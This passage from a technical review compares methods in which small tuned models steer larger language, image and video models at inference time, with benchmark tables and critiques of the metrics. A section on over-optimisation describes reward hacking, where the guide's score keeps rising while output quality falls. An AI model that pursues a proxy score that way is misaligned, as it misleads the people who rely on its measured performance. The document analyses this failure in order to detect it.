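4. The gold reward scores what the larger model writes.

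The small model is trained only on which response won, not on the scores. If steering raises the larger model's score, then what the small model learned, though imperfect, is still useful when applied to another model's text.

Zhou and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on two tasks. In the first, a model continues a truncated film review and should make it positive. The gold reward comes from a published sentiment classifier and equals the log probability that the review is positive minus the log probability that it is negative. In the second, a model summarises a Reddit post. For this task they trained a 7B reward model on human comparisons of summaries.

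The guide was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It was trained first with supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected responses, which taught it the format, and then with DPO. The version before DPO served as the untuned model. The targets were GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. All four were pretrained base models that learned the task only from the prompt, which for summaries included two worked examples.

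Zhou and colleagues compared chunk-level search with best-of-16 sampling, emulated fine-tuning and direct tuning of the large model on the same preferences. They used 1,000 test prompts and three random seeds. They kept the search settings fixed ($W = 4$, $K = 4$, $L = 5$) but reported emulated fine-tuning at the best of five guidance strengths from 1/4 to 4. Emulated fine-tuning needs the models to share a vocabulary, so they could run it only on the GPT-2 targets.

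### Search won on summaries, reweighting on sentiment

On summaries, search beat the other steering methods by a wide margin and nearly matched direct tuning. Every target except GPT-2 Large already summarised better than the tuned GPT-2 that steered it, and search still improved them. On sentiment, emulated fine-tuning at strength 4 came first on the GPT-2 targets and search came second. Emulated fine-tuning had the advantage of using the best of five strengths, which may partly explain its lead on sentiment and makes its loss on summaries more convincing.

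The scores for one Reddit post, about a woman whose boyfriend of nine months won't say he loves her, give a sense of the scale:

| Target | Unsteered | Emulated fine-tuning | Best-of-16 | Search | Direct tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | −3.56 | −2.02 | −1.03 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.77 | 1.61 | 2.51 | 3.04 | 1.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.98 | – | 2.03 | 2.80 | 2.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.27 | – | 2.67 | 2.88 | 2.61 |

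The tuned GPT-2's own summary of this post scored −1.05 and the untuned version's scored −2.67, but single outputs vary a lot. On one film review, the small pair used best-of-16 to pick from Llama 2 7B's continuations and chose a lukewarm one that scored −1.65, although Llama 2 7B's ordinary output scored 2.04.

The sentiment scores leave little room for improvement. The tuned GPT-2 on its own averaged 4.6, a score at which the classifier is 99% sure the review is positive. Differences between methods near that level are weak evidence of how well they would steer a model on a harder task.

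*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same two tests on newer targets, again using a GPT-2 pair as the guide. It added a tree search, which keeps every unfinished response it has tried and can return to an earlier one, whereas chunk-level search discards all but the best few. On sentiment with Qwen2.5 7B, chunk-level search averaged 4.36 and the tree search 4.79, which correspond to 98.7% and 99.2% on the classifier's scale. On summaries, the tree search raised the score of GPT-2 Large from −0.60 to 0.41, GPT-2 XL from −0.08 to 0.84 and Llama 3 8B from 1.89 to 2.19.

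Ding and colleagues describe the last of these as a 15.9% improvement, but the percentage means little because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary. The difference in reward is easier to interpret because it determines how often the simulated judge prefers the better summary. The judge prefers it 57% of the time for a difference of 0.30, and 73% of the time for the gain of 1.01 on GPT-2 Large. So the small pair helped the weak target much more than the strong one.

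Their results also show that best-of-$N$ and chunk-level search failed to improve Llama 2 7B Chat's summaries, which scored 2.14 without steering. Only the tree search raised the score, to 2.78. Zhou and colleagues had tested only base models, which have more to gain from a guide that favors good summaries.

### Beam width, chunk length and a trained scorer

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the tasks to where the useful changes are. Changing one token, from "hate" to "love", makes a review positive. A good summary depends on which facts it includes and how they fit together.

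Their tests of the search settings fit this explanation. With 16 candidates per round, keeping one unfinished response and sampling 16 continuations of it ($W = 1$, $K = 16$) worked best for sentiment. Keeping eight responses and sampling two continuations of each ($W = 8$, $K = 2$) worked better for summaries, probably because an opening that looks second-best can still lead to the best summary. Shorter chunks helped on sentiment, and a medium length was best for summaries. Ding and colleagues similarly found that single-token steps were usually best for sentiment and slightly longer steps for summaries.

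Short chunks hurt on summaries, which suggests that the running log-ratio is a poor forecast partway through a sentence. With a perfect forecast, more frequent selection would only remove bad text sooner. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, tested this more directly by training a separate scorer, also based on GPT-2, to predict the final reward from every unfinished response. They compared it with the log-ratio on the same two tasks. The trained scorer was clearly better for choosing among chunks, while the log-ratio was better for reweighting tokens, especially on sentiment. Using each where it worked best gave the highest scores, although the researchers had no theory to explain the difference.

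The log-ratio can also be used to train a larger model instead of steering it. In a preliminary experiment on sentiment, Zhou and colleagues used it as the reward for reinforcement learning on two larger models, and both scored higher than the small tuned model's 4.6. Training was faster when the models received the reward every few tokens rather than only at the end. So the scores for partial responses are useful, even if they are not accurate enough to rely on for every choice in a search.

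### Steering with the reward itself

The *Transfer Q* experiments test a narrower claim, because the same reward model guides the generation and grades the final output. A high grade shows that the procedure optimises the reward well, but it does not show that a pair of small models could have supplied that reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on six combinations of dataset, reward model and DPO-tuned starting model. All the starting models had about 7 billion parameters. The method earned higher average rewards than ARGS, Controlled Decoding and the DPO-tuned model on its own. Its average rescaled reward was up to 1.45 times that of Controlled Decoding. The researchers had no access to the original Controlled Decoding code, so they used an approximation without its trained component, and the comparison may understate that method's performance.

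They also asked GPT-4 to rate responses to 300 prompts. *Transfer Q* won or tied against Controlled Decoding on 65% to 67% of them in three of the setups, and against the DPO-tuned model on 70% to 77%. Counting ties with wins inflates these figures, since two equally good methods that tied on a third of the prompts would each win or tie on 67%.

A second set of experiments used a baseline tuned for a different reward from the one being optimised. The researchers created some mismatches by setting some of the weights in a reward model's last layer to zero, and took others from real pairs of reward models. A version of the method that ignored the mismatch did poorly. The full version, which gives more weight to completions that a model tuned for the right reward would have been more likely to write, earned the highest average reward in every case. The result matters to anyone who reuses a published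 model, because its developers probably had somewhat different preferences.

### From a small image model to a larger one

Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, moved the idea to image and video generation with a method called AlignGraft. The generators are flow models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image over a few dozen steps. At each step the network computes a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy image. AlignGraft adds the difference between a small tuned and a small untuned model to the velocity of the large one:

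$$v^*(z,t) = v_L(z,t) + w\,\big(v^{+}(z,t) - v^{-}(z,t)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the noisy image, $t$ is the noise level and $w$ is the guidance strength. The formula is the image counterpart of adding logits. It requires all three models to represent images and add noise in the same way, much as token-level reweighting requires a shared vocabulary.

Xie and colleagues prove that, for a single step, the formula shifts the large model's distribution at that noise level by exactly the small pair's ratio. Over a whole image, the formula is approximate because the pair's forecast is based on the small model finishing the image.

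In the main test, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters) steered the Large version (8 billion). One reward was GenEval, which automatically checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, position and colour. The small model's developers had used the GenEval score directly in reinforcement learning, so this experiment uses no artificial preferences, but the training reward is again used to score the results.

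| Model | Overall | Counting | Position | Colour of each object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untuned | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Small, tuned | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Large, unsteered | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Large, steered ($w = 2$) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Steering closed most of the gap to the small tuned model but didn't pass it overall. When the reward was PickScore, a model of human preferences between images, however, the steered large model scored higher than the small tuned one on both PickScore and HPS v2.1 (0.336 against 0.332 on the latter), a different preference model not used in training.

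The method also recovered 70% of the tuned model's gain on HPS v2.1 when transferring between two FLUX image models of equal size. In video generation, a pair of 1.3B models raised a 14B model's score on the same measure from 0.229 to 0.284, about as much as tuning had raised the small model's score. The motion quality score hardly changed. By parameter count, the two extra models add about 19% to the computation for video and 63% for Stable Diffusion.

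### Why stronger guidance eventually backfires

Xie and colleagues varied the guidance strength from 0.5 to 8 and measured six scores. Five rose and then fell as the strength increased. The scores for preferences and object composition usually peaked at a strength between 2 and 4. The sixth score, for legible text in images, rose and then levelled off.

This rise and fall is a sign of *over-optimisation*. A guide's score matches the true reward on most outputs but is wrong about a few. Mild guidance mostly favours good outputs, because they are far more common than overrated ones. Strong guidance favours the highest-scoring outputs, and a disproportionate share of those are overrated.

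Three possible outputs are enough to produce the curve. Suppose an ordinary output has probability 0.899 and a score of 0 from both the guide and the gold reward. A good one has probability 0.1 and a score of 1 from both. A flawed one has probability 0.001, a guide score of 2 and a gold reward of −2. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of strength times guide score, then rescaling, gives:

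| Guidance strength | Share of flawed output | Average guide score | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 31.9% | 1.22 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 79.8% | 1.79 | −1.40 |

The guide's score keeps rising, so someone who watched only that number would see no problem.

In AlignGraft, the small pair's implicit reward is an imperfect copy of the reward used in training, which is itself an imperfect copy of what people like. At high guidance strengths, images steered by the PickScore pair became gaudy and over-saturated, and those steered by the GenEval pair lost their scenery and ended up on plain white backgrounds. Xie and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the images get worse. That explains the white backgrounds, since a checker that counts objects doesn't penalise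 them. But the measured scores also fell, which reward hacking can't explain and which points to errors in the small pair's implicit reward. Strong guidance may also push the noisy images away from anything the small models saw in training, where the difference between their velocities is no longer a reliable guide.

The GPT-2 experiments may show the same pattern. The best strength for emulated fine-tuning on sentiment was 4, the highest that Zhou and colleagues tried, but on summaries it was 1/2 for GPT-2 Large and 1 for GPT-2 XL. This is probably because a small model can learn almost perfectly which words are positive, so its sentiment score stays reliable under strong guidance, while its score for summaries is less accurate and becomes unreliable at lower strengths. Developers therefore can't assume that a strength chosen on one task will suit another.

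### From the gold reward to real preferences

Experimenters can use a gold reward to detect the guide's mistakes, but if a search finds text that the gold reward itself overrates, the experiment counts it as a success. On held-out data, the sentiment classifier was 92.8% accurate and the summary reward model was 73.6% accurate, so the summary model disagreed with people on about a quarter of comparisons. A rising score on summaries is good evidence that the signal carried over from GPT-2 to Llama, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the summaries.

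The artificial preferences are also unusually easy to learn from, because they come from a single fixed reward function and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as DPO assumes. Real raters disagree with one another, and their choices may depend on length, tone or how much time they have to check the facts.

Ding and colleagues also ran a test without this match between training and scoring. They used general instructions and steered eight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with a published pair, Llama 3.2 1B before and after Meta's tuning. Two reward models unconnected with that tuning scored the answers, which gives 16 comparisons with the unsteered models. The tree search improved the score in all 16, while chunk-level search and best-of-$N$ each lowered it in five. For example, chunk-level search reduced the score of Tülu 2 7B from −6.48 to −8.04 on one of the reward models. General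 instructions are harder than film reviews, so the mismatch is not the only possible cause, but simple selection by a small pair is clearly less dependable here than the gold-reward results suggest.

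## Benchmark tests of adding a small model's tuning to a large model

Gold-reward experiments measure how well a small pair passes on one known preference. A developer choosing between steering and retraining needs a different comparison: how much of the benefit of tuning a large model can be had by tuning only a small one. To find out, researchers take a large model that exists in untuned and tuned versions, steer the untuned version with a small pair, and see how close it comes to the tuned version on standard tests. The usual summary is the share of the gap that steering closes:

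$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{steered score} - \text{starting score}}{\text{directly tuned score} - \text{starting score}}$$

Papers calculate the share of the gap closed from different starting scores. Mitchell and colleagues start from the small tuned model's score, so their shares measure only what the large model adds to it. Liu and colleagues start from the large untuned model's score, so their shares also include anything the small tuned model could already do by itself. A steered model that only matches the small tuned model closes 0% of the gap by the first measure and, on some tasks, more than 90% by the second.

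### Accuracy from pretraining, helpfulness from tuning

Mitchell and colleagues tested emulated fine-tuning on the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon model families. The small models each had 7 billion parameters, and the large untuned models had 65, 70 and 180 billion, respectively. The prompts were 256 everyday requests from a dialogue dataset published by Anthropic and 256 questions about science, history and daily life from the Reddit forum ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"). GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and separately estimated the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied with it.

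The researchers also ran the combination in reverse, adding the change from tuning a large model to a small untuned one. This has no practical use, since anyone who has the large tuned model can simply run it, but it helps to separate the effects of the two kinds of training. In their averages, 0 is the score of the small tuned model and 1 is the score of the large tuned model:

| Combination | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy |
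|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining, small tuning | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Small pretraining, large tuning | 0.73 | 0.31 |

Scaling up pretraining mainly improved the answers' accuracy, while scaling up tuning mainly improved their helpfulness. The helpfulness result held in all six combinations of model family and dataset, and the accuracy result held in all but Llama 1 on the ELI5 questions. Falcon's small base with large tuning scored −2.39 and −1.53 on accuracy, far worse than the small tuned model. The published average of 0.31 matches the individual results only if those two scores count as zero. With their actual values, the average is −0.35. Mitchell and colleagues had to run the 180B Falcon models at reduced numerical precision in that test, which may have contributed to the low scores.

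The practical combination, in the first row, produced two-thirds of the gain in accuracy but less than a third of the gain in helpfulness. A small model's tuning is therefore a poor substitute for a large model's tuning on helpfulness, which is the quality that tuning mostly improves.

The reliability of these numbers depends on how well GPT-4 judges answers. Mitchell and colleagues had crowd workers check 100 ELI5 answers for factual errors. The workers and GPT-4 agreed 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. GPT-4 found errors in about half of the answers, so random guesses would have agreed with it around 50% of the time. The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This makes GPT-4 a better fact-checker than hurried crowd workers, but not necessarily a good one, because the researchers didn't examine the cases in which both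 agreed. They didn't check the helpfulness scores in a similar way.

Code is easier to grade, because automatic tests determine whether a program works. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the Llama 2 models solved the following shares:

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Tuned 7B | 12.8% |
| Untuned 70B | 20.7% |
| Steered 70B | 22.0% |
| Steered 70B, multiplier 1.2 | 24.4% |
| Steered 70B, multiplier 1.5 | 25.6% |
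| Tuned 70B | 28.0% |

The multiplier here amplifies the difference between the large and small untuned models, not the effect of tuning. At 1.5, steering closes 84% of the gap between the tuned 7B and 70B models, but the untuned 70B model was already well ahead of the tuned 7B one. Out of 164 problems, ordinary steering solved two more than the untuned 70B model, steering with a multiplier of 1.5 solved eight more, and direct tuning solved twelve more. The 1.5 setting was the best of three tried on these same problems. On the ELI5 questions, larger multipliers reduced factual errors almost to the level of the tuned 70B model but made the answers somewhat less helpful.

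The same paper has the main test of blending two kinds of tuning. The researchers used DPO to make two versions of Llama 2 7B, one tuned only on preferences for helpful answers and the other only on preferences for harmless ones. While the model wrote, they mixed the two implicit rewards:

$$r_\lambda = \lambda\, r_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{harmless}}$$

Moving $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 smoothly traded off helpfulness and harmlessness, again as judged by GPT-4. Replacing the 7B base with the 70B base gave more helpful answers at the same rate of harmful ones. The comparison doesn't include a 70B model tuned directly on a mixture of the two datasets, so it shows that $\lambda$ controls the tradeoff but not how much quality is lost relative to direct tuning.

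### What the 88% average hides

Liu and colleagues' main result is that proxy-tuning closes 88% of the gap between Llama 2 70B and its chat version, averaged over five scores on established benchmarks. AlpacaFarm measures how often a simulated judge prefers the model's answer to an open-ended request. GSM consists of arithmetic word problems. ToxiGen measures how often the model continues a list of hateful statements with another one. TruthfulQA, the set of misleading questions, counts twice, once as multiple choice and once with free-form answers that must be both true and informative.

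Working out the gap for each task shows how uneven the results are. The last column applies the same formula to the tuned 7B model on its own, as if it were the steered model:

| Task | Untuned 70B | Steered 70B | Tuned 70B | Gap closed by steering | Tuned 7B | Gap closed by tuned 7B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 82.5 | 91% |
| GSM | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 23.0 | 32% |
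| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 55.9 | 52% |
| TruthfulQA, free answers | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 81.3 | 107% |
| Average | | | | 87% | | 76% |

(The rounded scores give 87% where the paper reports 88.1%.)

The 7B chat model scores 76% on its own, so most of the headline figure reflects how badly an untuned model does on these tests. An untuned model seldom answers open-ended requests properly and readily continues a hateful list, but even a small amount of competent tuning fixes both problems. On ToxiGen, the small chat model's score left no room for the large model to improve it.

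Arithmetic is the most informative of the five benchmarks because a model cannot solve the problems through style alone. Direct tuning raised the 70B model's score by 42 points, and steering raised it by 22. The steered 70B model scored 9 points higher than the tuned 7B model, while the directly tuned 70B model scored almost 29 points higher. With Llama 2 13B as the target, steering closed a larger share of the arithmetic gap (77%), but the gap was much smaller because the 13B chat model reached only 32.4%.

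Steering clearly beat direct tuning only on the free answers in TruthfulQA. The steered 70B model's answers were true 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model, and they were informative about as often (92.8% against 93.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning damages some of a model's knowledge and that steering avoids this by leaving the weights alone. Greater caution could also explain the result. The 7B chat model beat the 70B chat model on this test too, and it can't have done so by preserving the large model's knowledge, but its tuning and the honesty instruction in its prompt may have made it more cautious. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, where caution helps less, steering closed only 65% of the gap.

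Results at different guidance strengths on these questions support the second explanation. Truthfulness kept rising up to a strength of 2, the highest the researchers tried, while informativeness peaked at 0.4. They attribute the decline in informativeness to a growing tendency not to answer.

### Tuning that teaches facts or skills

The chat experiments mostly test whether a small model's way of answering can be transferred to a large model. Liu and colleagues also tested guides trained for specialised skills. For code, they used CodeLlama 7B Python, which Meta made by further training Llama 2 7B on a large amount of code. For trivia and arithmetic, they tuned their own 7B models on the benchmarks' training questions and tuned 70B models the same way for comparison.

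| Task | Tuned 7B | Untuned 70B | Steered 70B | Tuned 70B | Gap closed by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
| DS-1000 | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% |
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% |
| GSM | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% |

CodexEval is another name for HumanEval. The scores here are much higher than those in the previous HumanEval table because a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works. DS-1000 contains Python questions from the programming site Stack Overflow.

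On code, steering a larger model brought almost no improvement over running the small tuned model, CodeLlama 7B, alone, which takes far less compute. The steered 70B model scored 1.8 points higher than this guide on CodexEval and 3 points lower on DS-1000. The steered 13B model scored lower than the guide on both. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining adds little to a model that has already specialised. A related explanation is that training on code adds knowledge, and the small pair can transfer only what a small model was able to learn.

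Trivia questions, by contrast, depend on facts that the 70B model already has, and tuning mostly teaches it to give a short answer in the expected form. Steering supplied that form and came within half a point of direct tuning, while the small model alone was 7 points behind. This is the Yo-Yo Ma example on a large scale, and it is the paper's best evidence for the method's central idea. On arithmetic, steering closed 53% of the gap with a general chat guide and 76% with a guide trained on arithmetic, so the chat guide's low figure is partly due to how little its tuning had taught it about such problems.

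In these tests, the small model was better at the task than the untuned large one, but on multiple-choice questions about recent news, GPT-3.5 was well ahead of both small models. An untuned Llama 2 7B scored 28.4%, a version trained on recent news articles scored 37.2%, and GPT-3.5 scored 54.2% without steering. Adding the difference between the two small models raised GPT-3.5's score to 56.5%. The gain is small but statistically clear over about 3,500 questions, and it shows that the difference between two weak models can contain information that a much stronger one lacks. The conditions were favourable, because Liu and colleagues found the training articles by searching for each test question.

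### Passing on long reasoning

Since 2024, developers have trained models to work through problems at length, trying alternatives and checking their steps before answering. This behavior is harder to transfer than a polite tone, because the large model has to sustain it over thousands of tokens. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same formula could transfer it, and called the method ThinkLogit. Their small guide model was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 worked solutions written by its large reasoning model R1. The target was Qwen2.5-32B, which is 21 times larger and has had no such training. For comparison, DeepSeek had published a 32B model tuned on the same solutions.

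Each score is the average accuracy over eight attempts per question. The first four benchmarks are competition mathematics:

| Benchmark | Guide (1.5B) | Target (32B) | Steered target | Tuned 32B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 25% |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 | 38% |
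| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 | 26% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 | 21% |

The steered model beat both the guide and the unsteered target on all six. In one of the paper's examples, a problem about a cubic polynomial, the guide answered 100, the target answered 55, and the steered model reached the correct answer, 15, after identifying several of its own mistakes. So the combination can do more than imitate the better of the two models. The margin is sometimes tiny, though. On AIME 2025, the steered model gave only one more correct answer than its guide out of 240 (eight attempts at each of 30 problems).

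Overall, steering closed 30% of the gap to the tuned 32B model. The true share may be lower, because Zhang and colleagues cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, which probably hurt the models that reason at greatest length. Steering also closed 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B, another tuned version of the 32B model, but s1.1 was tuned on only 1,000 examples. A group able to tune a 32B model would therefore do better with a small, well-chosen dataset than with steering. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues reported that a variant with a specially trained guide closed 77% of the gap to s1.1. That figure uses an average score of 44.5 for s1.1, but the five scores they list for it average 50.5, which lowers the share to 52%.

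Longer answers alone do not explain the gains. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues forced a 32B model to keep writing by replacing its end marker with "Wait". Its answers grew to about 8,000 tokens, but it scored 49.1% on AMC 2023, below the unsteered target. They also tuned the target directly on 10,000 correct solutions written by the small guide. This helped about as much as steering on AMC 2023 (61.6% against 62.2%) but not at all on AIME 2025, where the tuned target stayed at 8.3% and the steered target reached 19.2%. The tuned model still wrote short solutions, so it seems to have learned some of the guide's answers but not to check them as the guide does.

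In the same experiments, the effect of steering depended heavily on the guidance strength. At the default of 1, steering raised the AMC 2023 score from 57.2% to 62.2%, but the score fell to 36.6% at a strength of 0.5 and to 41.9% at 1.5. Starting the guidance at the first token instead of after 100 tokens also lowered the score, to 50.9%, and made the text repetitive. Zhang and colleagues kept a strength of 1 across all their main tests and stress that it needed no adjustment for each task or model. That is an advantage, but a developer who wanted milder or stronger steering would have had a worse model than without steering.

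Most tests so far pair models from the same family, which favours steering. Llama 2 7B Chat and 70B Chat went through the same tuning, so the difference between the tuned and untuned 7B models is about as close as possible to the change that direct tuning would make in the 70B model. Zhang and colleagues instead used their Qwen guide on large models from Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and LG. Because the vocabularies differed, they matched each token to the one with the most similar spelling in the other vocabulary. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose for all three models, with LG's EXAONE gaining the most, at 25.9 points. On AMC 2023, however, the guide raised Llama 3.3 70B only from 53.8% to 55.8%.

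### How large the guide needs to be

Closing 30% of a gap with a guide of 1.5 billion parameters raises the possibility that a larger guide would close more. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, tested this on Qwen2.5 models. They used published versions that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning first, and added the difference between each small model and its base to a larger base model. Their target of 32 billion parameters also had a version trained directly in the same way. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the gap between the untuned and directly trained 32B models closed as follows:

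| Guide | Closed by steering | Range across benchmarks | Closed by the guide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 27% | 8% to 40% | – |
| 7B | 63% | 35% to 87% | 30% |
| 14B | 85% | 62% to 105% | 65% |

(For the smallest guide on one benchmark, Minerva, the paper prints a share of 84%, but its own scores give 33%.)

The result for the 1.5B guide is close to ThinkLogit's 30%, although the two small models were trained differently. Ouyang and colleagues caution that this guide was trained with a different prompt from the one they used, which may have weakened its performance here. The steered models again outperformed their guides. With the 14B guide, the 32B model scored 0.6 to 6.5 points higher than the guide on all six benchmarks, and it slightly beat direct training on Minerva.

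A good result therefore requires a guide nearly half the size of the target. The three models together have 60 billion parameters, almost twice as many as the target alone, and the 14B guide has to be trained with reinforcement learning. Steering makes the most sense when the small tuned model already exists.

A small model's tuning can still help a much larger model on easier problems. With guidance from a pair of 8B models, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 56.1% to 82.2% on arithmetic word problems, but only from 26.2% to 33.1% on the harder MATH500 set. The study did not include a directly trained 70B model for comparison.

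### Training the guide for its target

In all these tests except one variant of ThinkLogit, the small model was tuned without reference to the large model it would later steer. That variant used DPO on 10,000 pairs of solutions, one from each model, of which only one was correct. The aim was to teach the small model to correct the large model's mistakes without changing its correct reasoning. This raised the average score over the six benchmarks by only one point, from 42.5 to 43.5. Most of the mathematics scores improved, but programming fell from 54.1% to 52.4%, probably because all of the pairs came from mathematics problems. On AMC 2023, the steered model scored 63.7% when the training mixed pairs in which the small model was right with pairs in which the large model was right, compared with 57.2% or 51.9% when it used only one kind.

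Consistent Proxy Tuning trains the small model so that the combined output of all three models, rather than the small model's own output, gives the right answer. Every training step needs a prediction from the large model, which is expensive when that model is behind a paid interface. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, replaced most of those predictions with estimates from a statistical model fitted to a small sample of them. This raised average accuracy from 55.9% for the untuned models to 86.9%. Accuracy was similar to or better than that of Consistent Proxy Tuning, with 1.38% as many queries. They found ordinary proxy-tuning clearly weaker. A small model tuned for one large model in this way can no longer be moved freely to another.

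### Steering models that are already tuned

The targets in the reweighting tests date from 2023 to 2025, and almost all of them were untuned or had no training in long reasoning. A guide therefore had unusually large room to improve them. Developers now often publish large open models that already have reasoning training, so the more relevant case today is a target that is good at the task before steering.

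Zhang and colleagues took DeepSeek's tuned 32B reasoning model and added the difference that reinforcement learning had made to a 1.5B model. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025, or four and seven more correct answers out of 240, respectively. The small guide model scored 30.0% and 23.8% on its own, so a clearly weaker model didn't lower accuracy and may have raised it a little. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) tested a different way of combining models, nudging-style guidance, and found that results varied widely and that some models did worse with guidance than they did without it.

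## Benchmark tests of search and of specially trained guide models

An untuned target barely answers open-ended requests, so even a modest guide can improve it a lot. It is harder for a small guide to improve a model that already gives better answers than the guide does, but Zhou and colleagues report such improvements with chunk-level search. They steered Llama 3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned, with a pair of much weaker 7B models. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 34.4% to 37.9%. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. The significance of these gains depends on how the benchmark produces its scores.

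### How AlpacaEval 2.0 scores a model

The tested model and GPT-4 Turbo each answer the benchmark's 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo then judges each pair of answers, giving a probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model exactly as good as GPT-4 Turbo scores 50%.

Judges of this kind favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise and its win rate against its own standard answers fell to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

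$$P(\text{model wins on } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's overall advantage over the opponent, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the *length-controlled win rate*, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

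With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous chatbots (the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98). But length still affects the corrected scores. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the requested length. A steering method that changes the length of answers could therefore gain a few points without improving their content. The AlpacaEval scores below are length-controlled unless the text says otherwise.

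### Seven-billion-parameter pairs and stronger targets

Zhou and colleagues used two published pairs as guides, Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B, each with its version from before DPO. On their own, the tuned guides scored 13.2% and 9.5%. The best-of-$N$ columns show what the same pairs achieved by choosing among complete responses, with the target writing as many samples at a time as in the search:

| Target | Unsteered | Best-of-$N$, Zephyr pair | Search, Zephyr pair | Best-of-$N$, Tülu pair | Search, Tülu pair |
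|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

Search raised all ten scores. The largest gain, 4.7 points, came from the weaker pair steering the strongest target. In that pair, DPO had raised the small model's own win rate only from 9.0% to 9.5%, although its score from a separate reward model, UltraRM, had risen from −1.07 to 0.74. Tuning had apparently improved its ability to tell good answers from bad ones without making it much better at writing answers that beat GPT-4 Turbo's. That is enough for search, because the guide only has to recognise the better continuation.

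Emulated fine-tuning works only when the models' vocabularies match. With the two Llama 2 models, it lowered three of the four scores and raised the other by 0.4 points, even at the best of four guidance strengths.

The AlpacaEval results have no confidence intervals. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 35% has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, so the difference between two such rates has a standard error of up to about 2.4 points. The actual error of the difference is probably lower because both versions of the model answer the same prompts. Even so, the rise from 34.4% to 37.9% is weak evidence by itself. The consistency across five targets and two guides is more convincing, though the ten comparisons share the same prompts and unsteered scores.

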